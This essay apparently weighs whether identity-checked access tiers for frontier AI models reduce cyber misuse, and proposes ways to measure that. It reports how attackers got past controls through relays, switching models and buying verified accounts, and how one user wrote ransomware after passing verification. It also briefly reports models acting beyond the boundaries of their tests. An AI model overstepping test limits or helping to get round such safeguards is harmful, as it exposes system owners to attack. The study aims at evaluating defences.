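Anthropic concluded from such cases that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only through trusted-user programmes. It also found that researchers linked to adversarial states got around its controls by using relays and falling back on other models. A trusted-user programme would deny them Claude's best answers, but it would protect people only to the extent that the other models were less capable.

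### What a few months are worth

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that gates on the best models miss the main danger. Most cybercrime isn't held up by any single hard task, so criminals gain more from a fairly skilled assistant they can run in private than from the world's best exploit writer. The South Korean intrusions fit this argument quite well.

Access checks also keep tools from defenders. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

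The opposing view is that a short lead is valuable if defenders use it. OpenAI and AISI describe the lead as time to prepare. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, is the best example of a company using that time. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Its engineers, however, credit better techniques for directing the models as well as the models themselves (Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

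Mozilla's users still had to install those fixes, and many other programs update far more slowly than a browser. Suppose that the lead lasts L days, that defenders need F days to find a flaw and publish a repair, and that half of the remaining machines install it every h days. When the lead ends, the share of machines still exposed is

2^(−(L − F)/h)

The next table compares the 143 days between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 with the 64 days that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It uses illustrative values for F and h, with F set at 60 days.

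| Time for half the remaining machines to install the repair | Still exposed after a 143-day lead | Still exposed after a 64-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2% | 82% |
| 30 days | 15% | 91% |
| 180 days | 73% | 98% |

If the repair is installed quickly, the longer lead removes nearly all the exposure to that flaw. If installation is slow, or if the lead is barely longer than the time needed to write the repair, most machines are still open to attack when the ungated model arrives. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, also considers installing repairs the hard part that remains. In The Next Web's article, a critic named Papadatos says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

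Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. Within 48 hours, and for about $1,000 each time, the model built a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, without triggering any safeguards. If a user opened a web page, the attacker could read a file on their computer.

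Until recently, attacks like these had required much rarer tools or skills. Anthropic had earlier given 18 Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, which turned eight of them into working exploits. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

The Firefox result counts against the view that the delay was valuable. Mozilla had early access and used it very well, yet an open-weight model still broke every version that Ament and colleagues tested. But the attack was harder than the $1,000 price suggests. The team spent more than $100,000 on the whole project, and the attacks on the newest versions needed a separate, unpublished flaw that Mozilla has since repaired. Without the April fixes, GLM-5.3 might have broken Firefox much more easily. It failed to break Chrome after about another $100,000 of attempts, though Ament and colleagues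 caution that a stronger open-weight model might succeed, and early test results suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro may be one. OpenAI had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, including a high-severity flaw that Google then fixed, but nobody has established that such repairs are why the attacks on Chrome failed.

AI is only part of the reason defenders have so little time. CrowdStrike (2026) saw Belarus-linked activity just over 20 hours after the public disclosure of one flaw, and says attackers were getting faster before frontier AI models appeared. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix becomes public a week before its release and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw, users are exposed for five days before they can install the update.

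So far, the delay looks worthwhile for browsers, which update often and have large security teams, but doubtful for equipment that hospitals or small firms rarely update. To get better evidence, Anthropic or OpenAI could take each flaw that verified defenders have already found and ask the maintainer when the repair became public and when 50% and 90% of affected machines had installed it. The access check on Mythos gave real protection if most machines had the repairs before 28 August. If most still lack them, the defenders' head start mainly produced a long list of known flaws.

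Researchers could also run GLM-5.3 on the versions of the same software that people were using in April. If it finds a flaw that users had patched before GLM-5.3's release, the head start took away attackers' chance to exploit that flaw.

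## How to measure whether an access check reduces misuse

Patch dates can show whether defenders used their head start. It is harder to tell whether an access check kept attackers out, because an attack that never happened leaves no record.

The strongest evidence for gating is a lack of reported misuse. Anthropic's September threat report describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from Russian espionage to a network of fake dating apps, that used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. The report describes no misuse by users admitted through a verification programme.

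Anthropic says that some groups were trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes, so the missing cases weren't due to a lack of interest. But several things besides the access check could explain them.

### Other reasons for the missing cases

Anyone could use Fable without a special identity check, and it relied on filters to prevent misuse. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fable 5 passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Opus 4.8. If an attacker asked Fable for an exploit and Opus answered, an investigator could reasonably record the case as misuse of Opus. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's filters without finding a method that unlocked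 a wide range of hacking skills.

Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same underlying model but relied mainly on filters to prevent misuse of Fable and on a list of approved users for Mythos. It found no malicious hacking with either, so the comparison gives no reason to think the list worked better than the filters.

The models were also new. Allowing for the June suspension, Fable 5 was available for about 65 of the 274 days that Anthropic's cases cover. Mythos Preview was available for 147 of those days, but only to about 50 organisations at first and about 200 from June.

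Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they aren't a full count of misuse. This matters less here because an attack using Mythos would have been very notable, and Anthropic states in the section on hacking that it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos.

Undetected misuse is a bigger problem. One Russian team did its drone-weapon work from a single account and used eight others only for ordinary freelance jobs. A platform for virologists hid its users' requests behind a service that kept no data. Misuse of Mythos would be even harder to detect, because approved users are supposed to be looking for security flaws.

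The count also depends on how Anthropic defines misuse. It excludes the contractors who accessed Mythos Preview without permission in April, presumably because Anthropic found no sign that they did any harm with it.

### How little zero cases may mean

Suppose that the check made no difference, and that on average λ cases would have come to light in the period. If cases occur independently, the chance of seeing none is

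e^(−λ)

| Cases expected if the check did nothing | Chance of seeing none anyway |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

If we would expect only one case of misuse without an access check, there is more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none even with a useless check. Zero cases start to be good evidence that the check works when we would otherwise expect about three. Cases often come in clusters, for example when one gang controls many accounts, and this makes zero more likely for the same average.

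λ counts only the cases that come to light. If monitoring catches one case in ten, there would have to be about 30 real ones for three to surface.

Estimating λ requires both the number of users and the amount of use. Suppose a developer's ordinary models had 50 known cases of misuse among ten million users, who sent 100 million security-related requests. Its verified tier has 5,000 users, who sent ten million such requests. If risk depends on the number of users, we would expect 0.025 cases in the verified tier, so finding none would tell us almost nothing. If risk depends on the number of security-related requests, we would expect five, and finding none would be good evidence that the tier has less misuse. Outsiders can't judge the developer's record unless it publishes both numbers.

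Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish both. OpenAI's closest figure to a user count is its plan in April to expand to "thousands" of verified individuals and "hundreds" of teams, reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Anthropic has said how many organisations can use Mythos, but not how many people use it or how much.

No developer appears to have published the rate of misuse among its verified users, or the share of them whose access it has withdrawn. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its extra checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but does not estimate how much would remain.

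### What banned accounts can and can't measure

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) contains the largest public dataset on people whom a developer has caught misusing its models. The Anthropic researchers studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and scored its risk from 0 to 100. The score adds ratings of the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage.

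The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are using AI for riskier work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic became about 2.5 times better at catching the riskier accounts and no better at catching the rest, the share would rise by this much even if the attackers hadn't changed.

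The 832 accounts are also only some of those Anthropic banned. The researchers picked accounts with enough detail to classify what they did, which favours long and active operations over brief ones. Without the total number of bans or users, the study can't provide a misuse rate.

Even complete ban figures would be ambiguous. Suppose 200 attackers use a model and monitoring catches 30% of them, resulting in 60 bans. An access check then halves the number of attackers, and better monitoring catches 60% of those who remain. There are still 60 bans, but the number of uncaught attackers has fallen from 140 to 40.

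The study is more useful for showing what investigators should look for. The number of techniques an account used was a weak indicator of its risk. The strongest marker was lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to another inside a network after breaking in. Only 54 accounts used AI for this, and their average risk score was 56.4, against 46.8 overall. Hired penetration testers also move through networks this way, so the marker would probably be much less useful in a verified tier.

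The dataset could still provide a baseline, since it all predates Mythos Preview. For a fair comparison, Anthropic would have to run its old detection methods alongside its new ones for a while and publish the results of both.

### Choose the outcome before collecting the data

No developer appears to have run a proper trial of an access check. The designs below are proposals, mostly adapted from research on COVID certificates. Those studies reached different answers partly because they measured different outcomes and ended at different times.

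A developer can avoid some confusion by writing down the outcome, the comparison, the end date and the result that would count as failure, then giving the document to an outside body before the trial starts. A suitable main outcome would be the number of confirmed attempts to attack a system without its owner's permission. The developer should publish the total as well as the rate per million security requests, because the rate would halve if honest use doubled and the number of attempts stayed the same.

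A trial should count accidents separately from deliberate misuse, because a count of malicious users alone would miss them. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had seen its models act beyond the boundaries of their tests. Some such evaluations deliberately run with lowered safeguards. Checking a tester's identity does little to prevent this kind of incident.

Severity matters too, since a blocked login attempt and a stolen hospital database shouldn't count equally. Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for tricks that get past safeguards. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, the proposed scale would consider how far a bypass went, what it made possible and whether it had real effects. With some changes, it could also grade misuse. The risk score from the banned-accounts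 study would be a poor substitute because it includes the user's threat profile, so a verified user with a respectable employer could get a lower score for the same attack.

### Introduce the check in stages

One trial could be modeled on the staggered introduction of health passes in Canada and Britain. AI access tiers have also arrived in stages, from OpenAI's pilot in February to its release of GPT-6 Cyber in November. Anthropic introduced its three tiers first on its newest models, and had previously offered a single level of access on older ones.

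Comparing misuse before and after these dates is a poor test of the access check, because too much else changed at the same time. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that OpenAI also trained the new model to be more careful about users' intentions. If misuse fell after November, nobody could tell whether the check, the training or the small number of users was responsible. Governments that introduced health passes at the peak of a COVID wave had the same problem measuring their effect.

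A better trial would change only the check. A developer could keep the model and its filters the same and introduce the check on different cloud platforms in random order. Availability of such checks already varies by platform. In July, Anthropic didn't offer its verification programme on Google's Vertex AI, although Google Cloud later sold access to all three tiers.

Suppose two platforms each have 40 attacks a quarter, and one introduces an access check. Attacks on that platform fall to 20, while attacks on the other fall to 36 for unrelated reasons. The check's estimated effect is the difference between the drops of 20 and 4, or 16 fewer attacks a quarter. If misuse fell no faster on the platform with the check, that would be evidence against the check. If the platforms were already following different trends before the check began, as Scotland and England were before Scotland's pass,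 the trial couldn't show whether the check reduced misuse.

Such trials are hard to run when the outcome is rare. Suppose one group has ten attacks and an equally large group has five. If the check had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 30% of the time. With 40 attacks and 20, it would happen about 1% of the time. A developer may need to combine data from several quarters, or study a more common type of misuse than the one it fears most.

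Staggering the check by country would probably work badly, because many people in Anthropic's cases disguised their location. Removing the check from the most dangerous capabilities just to create a comparison group would be reckless. A trial would suit borderline work, such as analysing malware, where developers can reasonably disagree about whether a check is needed.

For the most dangerous models, a safer method is to pair a gated model with an ungated one of similar ability, price and filters, and compare the number of attacks per security request. Researchers can't simply compare Mythos with Fable, because their filters differ. They should drop any comparison model that later adds its own check, since keeping it would hide part of the effect. If the gated model gets as many attacks per request as the ungated one, the gate has probably failed to keep attackers out.

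A developer can also use a lottery to test whether early access helps defenders. When more qualified organisations apply than it can support, it could choose at random which join first and which wait three months. If the first group repairs no more flaws than the second, the head start isn't helping.

### Look for the missing attackers elsewhere

Attackers who switch platforms can make a useless check look effective. Suppose ten attackers, who each carry out one attack, move from a platform with a check to one without. Attacks fall by ten on the first platform and rise by ten on the second, so a researcher comparing the two changes would credit the check with preventing 20 attacks when it prevented none. Researchers should therefore also measure the total number of attacks across all platforms.

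A developer's records can miss use that moves to another developer's model. The virologists' platform sent a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse. Anthropic's records would show a series of successful blocks, while the research continued elsewhere. Zhipu's staff made a similar switch when Fable's filters interfered with their work.

Developers can sometimes follow people between companies. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its platform after being removed, and the tip led Anthropic to a network producing fake grassroots posts in Kenya. An outside body could do this routinely by collecting technical traces of banned operations, such as internet addresses and distinctive code, and counting how many reappear at other companies. If attacks on the gated model fall by 30 and similar attacks elsewhere rise by 24, the gate has prevented only six. **A rise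 elsewhere that cancels most of the fall would count against it.**

Nobody can collect such records from an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer. For those models, researchers would have to rely on companies that investigate break-ins, such as CrowdStrike in the South Korean bank cases. In each investigation, these companies could record which models they find evidence of. The evidence will be patchy, but if gated models become rarer in those cases and the total number of AI-assisted break-ins doesn't fall, a likely explanation is that attackers switched to ungated models.

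The June suspension was a small natural experiment. Everyone lost Fable 5 at once, and IBTimes UK reported that security teams fell back on Opus 4.8. Anthropic could check whether suspicious requests moved to Opus too. But Fable had been available for only three days, which leaves very little earlier data for comparison, and a total shutdown differs from a check that admits some people.

### Send in test applicants

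The earlier calculations depend on the share of malicious applicants that a check stops and the share of honest applicants it refuses. No developer has published either number, but sending test applicants through the check could provide estimates of both.

An outside organisation would prepare two sets of applications. In one, testers would pose as security professionals, using invented jobs, weak cover stories or borrowed company details. The other would come from real professionals with awkward but honest circumstances, such as a new business, no certificate or a Russian passport. The staff reviewing the applications shouldn't know about the test. Forging a passport is a crime, so any test with false identity documents would need the authorities' agreement. Most of the testing could use real identities with false purposes, which are harder to detect.

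If 100 false applicants apply and none get in, their true pass rate could still be as high as 3%. If false applicants get in as often as honest ones, the check isn't distinguishing between them. A high refusal rate among honest applicants would also count against the check. In July, Anthropic said it expected to wrongly decline some eligible applications, but gave no rate.

Tests of an access check should also cover what users can do after passing it. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes Anthropic's verification as not "exactly robust" and reports being able to write ransomware with Opus 4.7 after passing it. Guru and colleagues list ransomware development among the things Anthropic's filters are supposed to block. Helton's report is one person's experience from before the October tiers, but it is easy to test systematically.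 Testers could use verified accounts to request a fixed list of prohibited tasks, aimed at computers they own, and record how many requests succeed and how long it takes anyone to notice.

Testers could also try to buy verified accounts from the criminal brokers who already sell stolen AI accounts. If the check is a serious obstacle, a working verified account should cost far more than an ordinary one. Testers would have to confirm that the accounts work, since many sellers of false COVID passes took the money and delivered nothing.

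### Review a random sample of verified users

Automated monitoring finds only the kinds of misuse it is designed to detect. Reviewers can find what it misses by checking a random sample of verified accounts, including ones that have never triggered an alert.

The developers' rules make such a review possible. OpenAI doesn't normally let verified organisations use the service without data retention, and it forbids them to resell access or run customers' traffic through the same workspace. A reviewer should therefore find only the organisation's own security work there. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form likewise excluded organisations with zero data retention, though Anthropic now grants some waivers. Cyber Security News' *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access Blocked to All Users* gives a 30-day retention period for Mythos-class models, so reviewers need to draw a new sample at least every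 month, before the records are deleted.

For each apparent attack in the sample, the reviewer would ask the user for written permission to test that system, then confirm it with the system's owner. This is slow, but an application form can't establish whether a user will have permission for future work. Reviewers shouldn't skip users with excellent records. One criminal in Anthropic's cases claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted.

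A random sample can measure common misuse well but is likely to miss rare misuse. If reviewers read the activity of 300 accounts and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accounts are bad. In a tier of 5,000, nearly 50 accounts could still be bad. Reading 3,000 accounts would lower that limit to about five. As with the contractor transcripts, reviewers can also miss misuse in the activity they read, so planting some examples would help measure their accuracy.

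The developer should set a limit on unauthorised attacks before the review begins. Exceeding that limit would count against the access check. So would finding that verified users attack systems without permission as often as unverified users doing similar work. If many users in the sample can't show that they had permission, that is a warning even if nobody proves they broke the law.

### Report incidents and publish the basic figures

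Each developer sees only its own users, and serious cases may be too rare for any one company to learn much from them. A shared reporting system would let researchers combine cases if every company used the same definitions and included accidents, stolen accounts and failed attempts. Reports will probably rise in the first year as companies get used to filing them, so an early increase wouldn't mean the access check was failing. Repeated incidents with the same cause would be evidence of failure, especially if each one involved a verified account and the developer had already promised a fix.

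Developers could publish the following figures every quarter without revealing how their checks work.

| Figure for each tier | Result that would count against the gate |
|---|---|
| Active users and number of security requests | So little use that a clean record was likely anyway |
| Accounts removed, with misuse, theft and verification errors listed separately | Removals for misuse as common as among similar unverified users, with equal monitoring |
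| Time from first misuse to removal | Longer than a typical attack takes |
| Share of requests that nobody logs | A large or growing share |
| Refusals reversed after a second review | A large share, which would mean that the check often refuses honest people |

The time limit is hard to meet. In one of Anthropic's cases, attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so removing an account the next day would have been too late.

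A developer can improve several of these figures by investigating less, because it then removes fewer accounts for misuse and appears to have more trustworthy users. An outside body should therefore choose which accounts are reviewed and send the test applicants, and the developer should publish the staff hours it devotes to monitoring alongside the number of accounts it removes.
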